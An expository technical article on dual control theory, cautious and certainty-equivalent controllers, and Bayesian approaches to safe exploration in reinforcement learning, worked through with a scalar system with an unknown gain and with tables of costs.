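# Dual control, caution under model uncertainty, and safe exploration in reinforcement learning

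## Controlling a system whose behaviour is partly unknown

Dual control is the problem of using the same actions both to steer a system and to learn how it responds. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum posed it in 1960 in control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics concerned with making machines and industrial processes behave as their operators want. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Trials on a real robot or vehicle can do damage. Safe exploration means learning by trial while keeping the trials from causing unacceptable harm.

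Suppose a driver wants to hold 100 km/h in an unfamiliar car. The state is the gap between her actual speed and 100, and the control is the pressure she puts on the pedals. She uses feedback when she reads the speedometer and corrects her speed. A fixed rule that turns each reading into a pedal pressure is a feedback controller, or a policy in reinforcement learning. Unpredictable gusts and slopes are noise. The cost is the total penalty for time spent at the wrong speed and for hard presses on the pedals. She doesn't know precisely how strongly the car responds to its pedals. She would learn little from a gentle press, because a gust could have had the same effect. A hard press would be much more informative, but it could jolt her passengers.

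The smallest mathematical version has one state and one control:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is the control, and w(t) is noise with mean zero and variance q. The known coefficient a determines how much of a deviation persists without control. The gain b, the change in the state per unit of control, is unknown. The cost of each step is x(t+1)² + r u(t)², where r is the weight on control. Real problems have many states and are seldom linear. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats the next state as an arbitrary function of state, control and noise, and allows the dynamics, cost and constraints to be partly or entirely unknown. The scalar system still shows most of what goes wrong.

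### Beliefs, and planning with them

Before acting, the controller holds a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of b. Let it be Gaussian with mean m and variance v, and let the noise be Gaussian too. Once the controller has applied u and seen the next state, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, again Gaussian, with

m′ = m + [u v / (q + u² v)] (x(t+1) − a x(t) − m u),  v′ = q v / (q + u² v)

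The mean moves in proportion to the difference between the observed state and the state predicted from m. The variance shrinks by an amount that depends on the control. With v = 1 and q = 1, a control of 2 cuts the variance to 0.2, a control of 0.1 cuts it to 0.99, and a control of zero leaves it unchanged. Control theorists call this effect of an action on the controller's later uncertainty the dual effect.

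The numbers x, m and v together form the belief state, which consists of the physical state and the current distribution over what is unknown. Older texts call it the hyperstate or information state.

Planning over belief states uses dynamic programming, a method that the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. It works backwards. At the last step the best action is easy to find, since nothing follows it. At the step before, the controller weighs the immediate cost of each action against the best it can expect afterwards from wherever that action leads. Theorists call this second quantity the cost-to-go. Writing J for it,

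J_t(x, m, v) = min over u of E[ x(t+1)² + r u² + J_{t+1}(x(t+1), m′, v′) ]

where E is the expectation over both the noise and the unknown b. Bellman (1958), in *Dynamic Programming and Stochastic Control Processes*, treated a system driven by a random force whose distribution the designer knows. Putting m and v among the arguments of J extends the method to a system that the designer does not know.

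The extension is easy to write down but hard to carry out. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) removed even the term a x(t) in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, leaving only m and v in the belief state. They note that the recursion still generally has no closed-form solution.

### When the best estimate is enough

None of these methods is necessary for one important class of problems. The economists Herbert Simon and Henri Theil showed in the 1950s that with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, known parameters and additive noise, a controller loses nothing by acting as if its best estimate were true. *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (Theil, 1957) states that, under certain conditions, the best first action in a multi-period plan is the one that would be best if every uncertain element equalled its mean. The lecture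 notes *Certainty equivalence* trace the term "certainty equivalence" to Simon's 1956 paper and a similar result to Theil in 1954.

The scalar system shows why it holds. If b is known, the expected square of the next state is

E[x(t+1)²] = (a x + b u)² + q

The noise adds q whatever the controller does, so it cannot change which u is best. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an online computational economics lecture, checks this numerically over many future periods with a = 0.9 and b = 1. As the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 3, the optimal rule stays the same and only the expected cost rises. The result also holds when the controller sees the state through noisy measurements. Van de Water and Willems (1981) prove this in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory* for the discrete-time problem with linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise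 (LQG).

Now let b be unknown, with mean m and variance v. The same calculation gives

E[x(t+1)²] = (a x + m u)² + v u² + q

The control now multiplies both the estimate and its error. The new term v u² grows with the control, so the controller must now account for uncertainty when it chooses u. Suppose a, x, m and v all equal 1, q = 0.01, and there is no penalty on control. A controller that treats the estimate as exact chooses u = −1, which would bring the state to zero if b were 1. The expected squared state is then 1.01, the same as with no control. With half the control, u = −0.5, it falls to 0.51.

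Over several steps, the control also changes v′, and with it the cost-to-go, so an action slightly larger than is best for the current step may be worthwhile because of what the controller learns from it. An action that is too small yields less information, so a controller that holds back because v is large may never gather the data that would reduce v. Control engineers call this failure turn-off.

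Certainty equivalence can hold even when there is a dual effect. Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse proposed the classical sufficient condition, which is that past controls do not change the distribution of the estimation error. A system with an unknown gain does not meet this condition. Wang and colleagues show that acting on the best estimate can still be optimal at a single step if the expected cost-to-go is the same for every control. For most costs-to-go it is not, so a different action may be better than the one based on the estimate.

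The phrase "acting on the best estimate" is also somewhat ambiguous. Van de Water and Willems give a small example in which the coefficient a is random and positive, and replacing a with its mean gives the optimal control. If the same system is written with a = c² and c is replaced with its mean, the control is different and no longer optimal. They propose calculating the ideal control for each possible case and then averaging the controls. This fails when the gain b is unknown and Gaussian and there is no penalty on control, because the ideal control contains 1/b, which has no finite mean. The usual convention is cruder and simply replaces b with m. Modern usage of the term is much the same. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) describes it as fitting a model to data and then designing the controller as though the fitted model were the truth. Simon and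 Theil's theorem does not establish that this design method is optimal.

### The same problem with rewards

A reinforcement learner tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, whereas a controller tries to minimize its costs. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review that puts the two fields into one notation, defines the cost of a step as the negative of its discounted reward. The standard setting for reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward.

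The larger difference is in what the designer supplies. A control engineer usually starts from equations with a few unknown coefficients. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the designer in model-free reinforcement learning supplies a reward function and defines the states and actions but provides no knowledge of the dynamics, and the method by itself does not guarantee how the resulting system will behave. Model-based methods also learn a model of the dynamics from data, which brings them closer to the scalar system above. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term exploration for what control engineers call probing, which means acting differently from what present performance requires in order to learn.

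### A price on harm or a prohibition

Under a quadratic cost, doubling a deviation quadruples the penalty, but no deviation is forbidden. A controller that minimises expected cost will therefore accept a small chance of a very bad state if doing so lowers the cost enough elsewhere. A constraint such as |x| ≤ 1.2 forbids the states beyond the limit, however much they would lower the cost.

With Gaussian noise, no controller can obey such a constraint with certainty, because the noise can push the state past any limit. The designer has to weaken the constraint, for instance by allowing at most a 5% chance of crossing the limit at the next step. With this weaker constraint, the earlier example (a, x, m and v equal to 1, q = 0.01, no penalty on control) gives the following results.

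| Control u | Expected square of next state | Chance that the next state lies beyond 1.2 in size | Variance of b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 2.3% | 1 |
| −0.25 | 0.635 | 4.7% | 0.14 |
| −0.5 | 0.51 | 8.5% | 0.04 |
| −1 | 1.01 | 23% | 0.01 |

The control with the lowest expected cost for this step, −0.5, breaks the 5% rule. The rule allows nothing much stronger than −0.25, which has a higher expected cost and gives less information about b. Of the four controls in the table, doing nothing is the safest for one step, but it leaves the variance of b at 1.

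Adding a constraint can also make certainty equivalence suboptimal, even when all the parameters are known. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) proves that treating the disturbance as equal to its mean remains optimal when the controller plans a single step, but for longer plans the result holds only in part of the state space.

Whether to prohibit a harm or only penalise it depends on whether the system can recover from it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends strict constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as in a road collision, and penalties where the system can correct the violation, as when a car goes slightly too fast. However, strict constraints need an accurate model and make the controller conservative.

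In practice, safety constraints and penalties are less distinct than they look. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a limit on the expected total of some safety cost as one of the most popular constraints in reinforcement learning. Because expectations add, an algorithm can enforce this limit by subtracting a weighted safety cost from the reward and adjusting the weight, which is the Lagrangian method. Brunke and colleagues accordingly group limits on expected cost with penalties in the weakest of their three levels of safety, below constraints that hold with a stated probability and constraints that always hold.

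### What safe exploration can mean

In the strictest sense, safe exploration means that the learner never violates a constraint while learning. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, distinguish it from safe reinforcement learning in general by requiring every intermediate policy to be safe, as well as the final one. They add that this is almost impossible for a learner that starts with no knowledge of its environment, because it could discover a dangerous action only by taking it. They therefore assume a prior model that gives, for each state and action, a set of possible next states that is certain to include the true one. Such guarantees are often probabilistic. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that every policy its algorithm tries satisfies the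 constraints with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of iterations and δ is a small number that the user chooses. If δ is one in a million, the risk of any violation over a thousand iterations is at most one in a thousand.

Other authors allow violations but limit them. The limit may apply to the learning period itself, as in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where with high probability the violations total no more than a fixed amount during an initial phase and then stop. Often the limit is instead the expected budget that Wachi and colleagues describe, which does not distinguish frequent brief violations from rare long ones. A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per run allows a policy that takes one unsafe step in every hundredth run, but also one that takes a hundred unsafe steps in one run out of ten thousand. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023)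 avoids this by requiring its limits to hold with probability one, even during training.

A third tradition defines safe exploration by whether the learner can get back. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that most exploration algorithms assume every state can be reached from every other, so the learner can eventually recover from any mistake. That assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash. They call a policy safe if, whenever someone halts the exploration, a return policy exists that brings the system home with at least a chosen probability, averaged over the learner's belief about the dynamics. In one of their examples, two maps are equally likely and the way home differs between them. A return route exists on either map, but the trip is unsafe because the traveller does not know which route to take. Another example shows that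 the same action in the same state can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one, which is an objection to defining safety by a list of permitted states. Deciding whether any safe policy exists under their definition is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can check.

The last meaning of safety needs no separate constraint. It requires only that the expected loss stay finite and, in the long run, small relative to the time spent. Theorists measure this by regret, the extra loss a learner incurs compared with a controller that knew the system from the start. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that standard theory gets its guarantees by assuming that every loss is bounded, which lets a learner try everything and make up for it later. They drop this assumption and study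 a learner that either commits to an existing policy, whose reward may be arbitrarily negative, or abstains and receives zero. They prove that always committing in the first round can make expected regret infinite, and that when every situation lies far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will approach zero. A learner that abstains finds out nothing about what committing would have brought, just as a controller that applies zero control finds out nothing about b.

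### Inherited, rederived, not taken up

The same mathematics can lead two fields to the same idea independently, so similarities between dual control and safe exploration do not show that one borrowed from the other. An idea counts as inherited if the later work cites the source, rederived if the same result appears without the citation, and not taken up if a search finds no counterpart. Citation is a crude test because authors cite papers they have barely used, and they absorb ideas from textbooks and colleagues without learning where those ideas began. The label "rederived" is therefore not an accusation, and a single overlooked paper could overturn the label "not taken up".

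## Feldbaum's dual control problem and its return as Bayesian reinforcement learning

Alexander Feldbaum (1913–1969) was an electrical engineer who took a second degree, in mechanics and mathematics, by correspondence. According to ipu.ru's *Alexander A. Feldbaum*, a biography from the Moscow control institute where he worked, he won a State Prize in 1953 for analogue computers. In the early 1950s he also explained the general problem of optimal control to a group of mathematicians around Lev Pontryagin, who later discovered the maximum principle, one of the main theorems of the subject. His laboratory at the institute built automatic optimisers, devices that search for the best setting of a process while it runs. An optimiser has to disturb the process to find out which changes improve it, and every disturbance does some harm. In 1959 and early 1960 Feldbaum published work on how such devices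 behave under random disturbances, and his first paper on dual control followed later in 1960.

*Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) first compared the basic problems of communication and automatic control. A radio receiver has to extract a message from noise but has no influence on what the transmitter sends, whereas a controller influences the signal from which it has to learn. The paper then posed the problem of designing a closed-loop controller that is optimal in a statistical sense. Two months later, *Dual control theory. II* (Feldbaum, 1960) gave the general solution. It derived the optimal algorithm first for an open-loop system, in which the controller receives no measurement of the output, and then for a closed-loop system, where the solution is generally nonlinear. *Theory of dual control* (Feldbaum, 1961) worked through the stabilisation of a linear system under a mean-square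 error criterion and the search for the lowest point of a parabola, which gave a statistical treatment to the problem of his earlier optimiser. *Dual control theory. IV* (Feldbaum, 1961) extended the algorithm to systems with memory and with several inputs and outputs.

Rantzer, in *Dual Control Revisited*, a set of lecture slides, reduces the programme to one line: "Control should be probing as well as directing".

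A year later, in *On optimal control of Markov processes*, Feldbaum (1962) let the system's unknown characteristics change at random, and found that the optimal controller stores new information while its old information decays. In the scalar system, the random change adds a constant to the variance v at every step. Without control, v then grows, so the controller can never finish learning.

In the United States, Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba were working on the same problem under the name of adaptive control. Their 1959 paper *On Adaptive Control Processes* described a process by its physical state together with an "information pattern", which holds what the controller has learned so far, and applied dynamic programming to the pair. They expected closed-form solutions only occasionally and otherwise relied on the new digital computers.

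### How an unknown system becomes a known one

The first section gave the Bellman equation over the belief state (x, m, v). The equation works because the belief state's transition law contains no unknowns.

The controller predicts that the next state will be a x + m u. Its prediction error is (b − m) u + w, which under the current belief has mean zero and variance q + u² v. Let ε be the error divided by its standard deviation, so that ε is a standard Gaussian variable whatever the control. The update rules then become

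x′ = a x + m u + √(q + u² v) ε

m′ = m + [u v / √(q + u² v)] ε

v′ = q v / (q + u² v)

The gain b no longer appears in the equations. All the coefficients are known, and the only random quantity is ε, whose distribution is also known. However, the system is no longer linear, because u now appears under a square root and in a denominator. The same ε drives both the state and the estimate, since a deviation of the state from its prediction also gives information about b.

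These equations also imply that the variance of m′, given current information, is u² v² / (q + u² v), which equals v − v′, the reduction in variance from learning. A controller that expects to learn more must therefore expect a larger change in its estimate.

Written out for this system, the Bellman equation is

J_t(x, m, v) = min over u of { (a x + m u)² + (v + r) u² + q + E[ J_{t+1}(x′, m′, v′) ] }

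The term v u² is the source of caution, and the benefit of probing enters only through J_{t+1}.

Another way to enlarge the state is to add b itself. In the hidden state (x, b), b stays constant and x follows the original equation, which is now nonlinear because it multiplies the state variable b by the control. Klenske and Hennig (2015) prefer this form in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. When the controller has only noisy measurements of x, its exact belief about b is no longer Gaussian, so m and v no longer describe it fully.

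### A gain of unknown sign

A two-step example shows what the last term of the equation does. Let x start at 1 and let a = 1. The gain b is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the controller knows the strength of its control but not its direction. There is no noise and no penalty on control, and the total cost is x1² + x2².

The mean of b is 0. A controller that takes this mean for the truth believes that no control has any effect, so it has no reason to apply one and chooses u = 0. A cautious controller calculates the expected square of the next state,

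½ (1 + u)² + ½ (1 − u)² = 1 + u²

and also chooses u = 0. The state stays at 1, neither controller learns anything, and both face the same decision at the second step with the same result. Each pays 1 + 1 = 2.

Now suppose the controller first applies a small probe e. The state moves to 1 + e if b is +1 and to 1 − e if b is −1. Since there is no noise, the new state reveals the sign of b, and the controller can then bring x2 exactly to zero. The expected total is 1 + e², which is 1.01 for a probe of 0.1 and 1.0001 for a probe of 0.01.

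Smaller nonzero probes always have a lower cost, but a probe of exactly zero has a cost of 2. The problem therefore has no optimal control, because the cost can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. This happens because measurement is perfect, so even an arbitrarily small movement resolves the uncertainty.

With noise of variance q at each step, a small probe may go unnoticed. The controller now observes x1 − 1 = b u + w, and Bayes' rule gives b the new mean

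m′ = tanh( u (x1 − 1) / q )

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to +1. The best second control is −m′ x1, which leaves an expected cost of x1² (1 − m′²) + q. Averaging over both signs and over the noise, by numerical integration, gives the following totals for q = 0.01, a noise standard deviation of 0.1.

| First control u | Chance that the likelier sign is the wrong one | Expected total cost |
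|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.03 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 1.48 |
| 0.15 | 6.7% | 1.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | below 0.0001% | 1.27 |
| 1 | below 0.0001% | 2.02 |

The best probe is about 0.25, or 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. A weaker probe too often leaves the controller uncertain, while a stronger one pushes the state further in what may be the wrong direction and adds almost no information. If the noise is ten times smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best probe shrinks to about 0.04 and the cost falls to about 1.002. At any noise level, some probe has a lower cost than doing nothing.

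By symmetry a probe of −0.25 is just as good, so the cost curve has two minima with a hump at zero. Klenske and Hennig found the same shape for a gain with a Gaussian prior, in the belief state they plotted. They averaged the cost of each first control over samples of b and the noise, with the second control chosen optimally.

Rantzer describes a similar practical problem. An engineer wants to point an antenna at a target, but the received signal strength shows only how far off the antenna is, not on which side. The controller has to move the antenna to learn the sign of the error, and half the time the first movement makes reception worse.

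### When learning gives no reason to change the control

In the sign problem, the control has a dual effect, and ignoring this effect nearly doubles the cost. Control theorists wanted to know in which problems they could safely ignore it.

*Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1974) starts by distinguishing feedback policies from closed-loop policies. A feedback policy uses all the measurements made so far. A closed-loop policy also accounts for future measurements and how present actions will affect what they reveal. Only a closed-loop policy can be actively adaptive, meaning that it acts in order to learn. A feedback policy learns passively from the data its control actions happen to produce.

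Their theorem covers systems with linear dynamics, known coefficients, additive noise and a quadratic cost, in which the controller must estimate the unknown state from a sensor that may be nonlinear. It does not cover an unknown gain b, because adding b to the state makes the system nonlinear through the product b u. Control has no second-order dual effect if the covariance of the estimation error does not depend on past controls. By the theorem, certainty equivalence holds for every choice of cost weights if and only if control has no such effect.

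The "if" half holds because the expected cost-to-go splits into a quadratic function of the state and a remainder that depends on how large the estimation errors will be. If the controls cannot change those errors, the remainder is constant, so the best control is the one that would be best if the state were known.

For the "only if" half, suppose that acting on the estimate is always optimal. Then the remainder either does not depend on the control or is smallest exactly at the certainty-equivalent control. Bar-Shalom and Tse ruled out the second case. A higher penalty on control changes the certainty-equivalent control but does not change the remainder, so the remainder could not be smallest at that control for every penalty.

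This argument stood for almost fifty years, until Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found a gap in it. If the estimate of the state is zero, the certainty-equivalent control is zero whatever the penalty on control, and the coincidence can occur. In their counterexample, a scalar state starts from a standard Gaussian distribution. The sensor gives no information at the first step and only the sign of the state at the second. The estimate at the first step is zero, so the certainty-equivalent control is zero. A nonzero control would shift the distribution of the next state to one side and make its sign easier to predict, so the sensor reading would give the controller less information. Zero is therefore the best control for both steering and learning, and certainty equivalence holds even though the dual effect is present.

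Derpich and Yüksel replaced the 1974 condition with a weaker one that still guarantees certainty equivalence. It requires past controls to leave the estimation error unchanged only under policies in a restricted set, which must contain an optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. They illustrate the difference with a sensor that is exact while the state is within a certain range and noisy outside it. A large enough control would push the state out of range and make the measurements noisy, so the 1974 condition fails. The optimal controller always keeps the state within range, so it is unaffected by this possibility.

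In October 2026 Wang and colleagues moved the test from the estimation error to the cost-to-go. Suppose that in their system, which has no physical state, the cost-to-go is m² + λ v for some number λ, and that a control reduces the variance by η. Since the mean becomes more spread out by the same amount, the expected cost-to-go is

m² + λ v + (1 − λ) η

When λ = 1, the two effects cancel and the certainty-equivalent control remains optimal for this step. When λ is above 1, learning lowers the expected cost, so the controller should probe.

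For general smooth cost-to-go functions, Wang and colleagues prove that the cancellation occurs exactly when J satisfies the heat equation,

∂J/∂v = ½ ∂²J/∂m²

which in physics describes how heat spreads along a rod, with v here in the place of time. Under mild conditions, the solutions are the functions of the form E[φ(b)], the average over the current belief of a cost that depends only on the true gain. A controller would face such a cost-to-go if someone were going to tell it the true value of b after the current step whatever it did, and it would then have no reason to pay for the information itself.

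When λ is below 1, learning raises the expected cost-to-go. This cannot happen with the exact optimal cost-to-go, because a controller can always ignore what it has learned. It can happen with an approximate one, so planning with a poor approximation may produce a controller that avoids information for no good reason.

Wang and colleagues' result covers only cases where the certainty-equivalent control already minimises the cost of the current step, which excludes the scalar regulator, with its term v u². They also take the cost-to-go as given, and do not show that acting on the best estimate is optimal over a whole horizon.

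A dual effect can arise even when every coefficient is known. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, considers a sensor whose noise variance is 1 + x², so it is most accurate near zero. In his one-step example, staying at zero yields about three times as much expected information as moving to 2 (0.55 against 0.17 nats). With constant noise, the two actions would be equally informative. Active inference is a theory in which agents choose actions partly for the information they expect to gain, and researchers in that field had proved that this motive disappears in linear-Gaussian models. Corva, an independent researcher, considers their result a rediscovery of certainty equivalence, fifty years later and in different terms.

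### The same equation in reinforcement learning

Michael Duff's 2002 doctoral thesis, *Optimal Learning*, brought the belief-state equation into reinforcement learning as the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Operations researchers had studied such problems since the 1960s. The learner knows the states, actions and rewards, but not the transition probabilities. For each state s and action u, it keeps a count n(s, u, s′) of how often the next state was s′, starting from initial counts that express its prior. These counts define a Dirichlet distribution, the standard Bayesian belief about a set of unknown probabilities. For example, if success and failure each start with a count of 1 and an action succeeds in three of four trials, the counts become 4 and 2. The learner then gives the next trial a 4/6 chance of success.

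The state and the table of counts together form the belief state, and the Bellman equation is

V(s, n) = max over u of { R(s, u) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′) V(s′, n′) }

Here R is the reward, γ is a discount factor below 1, p(s′) is the fraction of the counts for s and u that belong to s′, and n′ is the table of counts after adding one for the transition that occurred. Each term in this equation corresponds to a term in the equation for the unknown gain.

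| | Scalar system with unknown gain | Bayes-adaptive decision process |
|---|---|---|
| Physical state | x | s |
| Belief | mean m and variance v | table of counts n |
| Immediate term | expected cost (a x + m u)² + (v + r) u² + q | reward R(s, u) |
| Prediction of the next state | Gaussian, mean a x + m u, variance q + u² v | shares of the counts |
| Belief update | m′ and v′ from Bayes' rule | add one to a count |
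| Future term | E[J_{t+1}(x′, m′, v′)] | γ Σ p(s′) V(s′, n′) |
| Choice | minimise | maximise |

In the scalar system, every control gives information about the same b, and a stronger control gives more. When the learner instead keeps a separate count for every state and action, a trial gives information only about the pair tried, and an action has no weaker version. Probing then means choosing an action that the learner has seldom tried. Caution is also harder to recognise. A learner that plans with the average transition probabilities has already allowed for its uncertainty about the next step, just as the averaged Gaussian in the table has variance q + u² v rather than q. Such a learner is closer to a cautious controller than to a certainty-equivalent one.

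Klenske and Hennig regard dual control and Bayesian reinforcement learning as the same idea. They also explain when the full equation is worth solving. Simpler methods add an exploration bonus to uncertain options, or draw one model at random from the belief and act optimally for it, without calculating how an action will change later beliefs. This does little harm when the learner can restart the task many times under the same dynamics. In a single continuing run, however, the learner cannot count on returning to a familiar state, and poorly planned exploration can be disastrous.

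### Three ways to approximate it

BEETLE, an algorithm that Pascal Poupart and colleagues published in 2006, does most of its computation before the learner acts. For a fixed plan, the expected reward is a polynomial in the unknown transition probabilities, because the probability of a sequence of events is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The optimal value function is the upper envelope of many such polynomials. Each further planning step multiplies in more factors, and the polynomials soon become too long to store. BEETLE therefore projects them onto a fixed set of simpler functions and updates them only at a sample of belief states. The learner can then choose actions quickly, but the quality of those actions depends on how well the simpler functions fit the polynomials.

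BAMCP, by Arthur Guez, David Silver and Peter Dayan (2012), plans while the learner is acting and only from the current belief state. It simulates many futures and builds a tree of their actions and outcomes. Because updating the belief at every branch would be slow, BAMCP draws one complete model from the current belief at the start of each simulation and keeps it to the end. Models that make a history likely produce it more often, so the models in the simulations that reach a given branch are already in the proportions given by Bayes' rule. With enough simulations, the chosen action approaches the Bayes-optimal one. In practice, the time available for each decision limits the depth of the tree, so the search may miss the value of information that becomes useful only much later.

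VariBAD, which Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces explicit planning with training. The designer supplies a large family of related tasks, such as making a simulated robot run in different directions. One neural network takes the history of the current task and outputs a mean and a variance for each of a few hidden variables. It is trained so that these variables predict rewards and next states. The means and variances form an approximate belief about the task, which a second network uses together with the physical state to choose an action. Training maximizes the total reward from the first step on, so the policy can learn to probe early when doing so increases that total. The family of tasks serves as the prior, and if the real task lies outside it, the belief can be wrong even when its variance is small.

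All three keep the enlarged state and approximate some other part of the problem. Tse and Bar-Shalom had already taken this approach in control engineering in the 1970s, when they expanded the cost-to-go around a predicted trajectory.

### Why no one solves it exactly

The most obvious obstacle is size. For one unknown gain, the belief state has three components, and a grid with 100 values of each has a million points, which a computer handles easily. For a system with two states, one control and all six coefficients unknown, a general Gaussian belief about the coefficients has six means and 21 variances and covariances. Including the two physical states makes 29 numbers, and a grid with 100 values of each would need 10⁵⁸ points. Belief states made of transition counts have the same problem. Ten states and five actions require 500 counts, and each step branches into 50 combinations of action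 and next state, which gives about 10¹⁷ possible sequences over ten steps.

Dual control problems rarely have closed-form solutions. Klenske and Hennig carry out the two-step calculation for a Gaussian gain. The best second control is a fraction with the updated mean in the numerator and its square in the denominator, and the updated mean depends on the unknown b and on the noise. To choose the first control, the controller must average the square of this fraction, and that average has no closed form. Each additional step nests another minimisation and another average inside the last and raises the degree of the expressions. Sampling can replace the averages for two steps, but in 2015 Klenske and Hennig knew of no successful use of it over longer horizons with continuous states. They mention exact solutions for a few simple systems, such as the one Jan Sternby found in 1976.

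Over an infinite horizon, even proving that the Bellman equation has a unique solution and that the standard algorithms find it is difficult. The economists Nicholas Kiefer and Yaw Nyarko established an exact theory in the late 1980s, but only for bounded costs and a limited range of controls, which excludes the quadratic cost. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, extend the theory to costs that grow quadratically, again without a physical state. They use the exchange between variance and mean described above, in which any decrease in v is matched by an equal increase in the spread of m, so the expected value of m² + v is the same after every control. Because no control can raise this expected value, the error measured relative to m² + v shrinks by a fixed factor with each round of dynamic programming.

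To avoid some technical difficulties, they replace the Gaussian ε with a random variable that takes only countably many values and has the same mean and variance. They prove that, with this substitute, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution in the relevant class of functions, an optimal policy exists, and the usual algorithms converge even with computational errors, provided the errors tend to zero. It remains unknown how close the substitute problem's optimal costs and policies are to those of the Gaussian problem, and convergence does not reduce the number of belief states a computer would have to visit.

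## One unknown gain under three controllers

The scalar system with a single unknown gain is simple enough that a few lines of algebra give two of its controllers, and a computer can find the optimal one. For a belief with mean m and variance v, the expected cost of one step is

E[x(t+1)² + r u²] = (a x + m u)² + r u² + v u² + q

A certainty-equivalent controller acts as if b were exactly m, which amounts to leaving out v u². The remaining cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to u, 2m(a x + m u) + 2r u, equals zero. This gives

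u = −a m x / (r + m²)

A cautious controller minimises the whole expression. The extra term adds 2v u to the derivative, and the control becomes

u = −a m x / (r + m² + v)

Caution is therefore certainty equivalence plus a penalty of v u². The cautious controller behaves as though the coefficient on u² in the cost were r + v instead of r. The cost function fixes the weight on this penalty at 1, because it counts the squared state once. If it counted the squared state twice, the weight would be 2. The pessimism penalties of later reinforcement learning look similar, but the designer usually has to set their weight.

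Klenske and Hennig trace the cautious rule to Stuart Dreyfus in 1964. He called it "open loop optimal feedback", a name they find misleading because the controller does respond to every new measurement. Åström's *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications* (1975) derives the same rule for systems with many unknown coefficients, following Åström and Wittenmark's *Problems of Identification and Control* (1971). Åström called it one-step control because it minimises the expected loss over only one step.

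### What each controller pays and learns

In this example, a, x, m and r all equal 1, and the noise variance q is 0.1. The table compares the controls for a moderately uncertain gain (v = 10) and a very uncertain one (v = 1000). The costs exclude the noise, which would add 0.1 to each.

| Variance of b before | Controller | Control u | Expected cost | Variance of b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
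| 10 | none | 0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 10 | cautious | −0.083 | 0.917 | 5.9 |
| 10 | certainty-equivalent | −0.5 | 3.0 | 0.385 |
| 1000 | none | 0 | 1.0 | 1000 |
| 1000 | cautious | −0.001 | 0.999 | 990 |
| 1000 | certainty-equivalent | −0.5 | 250.5 | 0.4 |

With v = 10, the certainty-equivalent controller calculates an expected cost of 0.5, split equally between the remaining deviation and the control. The true expected cost is 3.0, because the uncertainty adds 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. The controller would do better to apply no control. It does learn the gain almost completely, although it doesn't choose its input for that purpose.

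The cautious controller improves on doing nothing by 8%. It cannot do worse in a single step, because zero is one of the controls it can select. With v = 1000, the improvement shrinks to 0.1% and 99% of the uncertainty remains.

### Caution as economic policy

If there is only one decision to make, the last column of the table is irrelevant and the cautious control is correct. The economist William Brainard made this argument for economic policy in 1967. His policymaker wants to bring a quantity such as national income to a target but does not know exactly how strongly it responds to the policy instrument.

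Suppose the gap to the target is 1 and using the instrument carries no penalty. The cautious rule closes a fraction m²/(m² + v) of the expected gap. If the instrument's effect has mean m = 1 and standard deviation 0.5, its variance v is 0.25 and the policymaker should aim to close 80% of the gap. If the effect were known exactly, Brainard's policymaker would aim to close the whole gap, however large the other disturbances to the economy were.

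Brainard also found that this advice can reverse when the uncertainties are correlated. Let c be the covariance between the gain b and the disturbance w. The expected squared deviation gains a term 2c u, and the best control becomes

u = −(m × gap + c) / (m² + v)

With a covariance of c = 0.3 in the same example, the control is −1.04, slightly stronger than if the effect were known. With c = −0.3, it is only −0.56. A positive covariance favours stronger action because the instrument then has its largest effect when the disturbance has pushed the economy furthest in the wrong direction. A policymaker who knows only the variance of b therefore cannot tell whether the advice to do less under uncertainty applies.

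The same thing happens in control when the coefficient a is unknown as well as b. Writing a for its estimate and c for the covariance between the two errors, Åström's one-step rule becomes, with the price r put back in,

u = −(a m + c) x / (r + m² + v)

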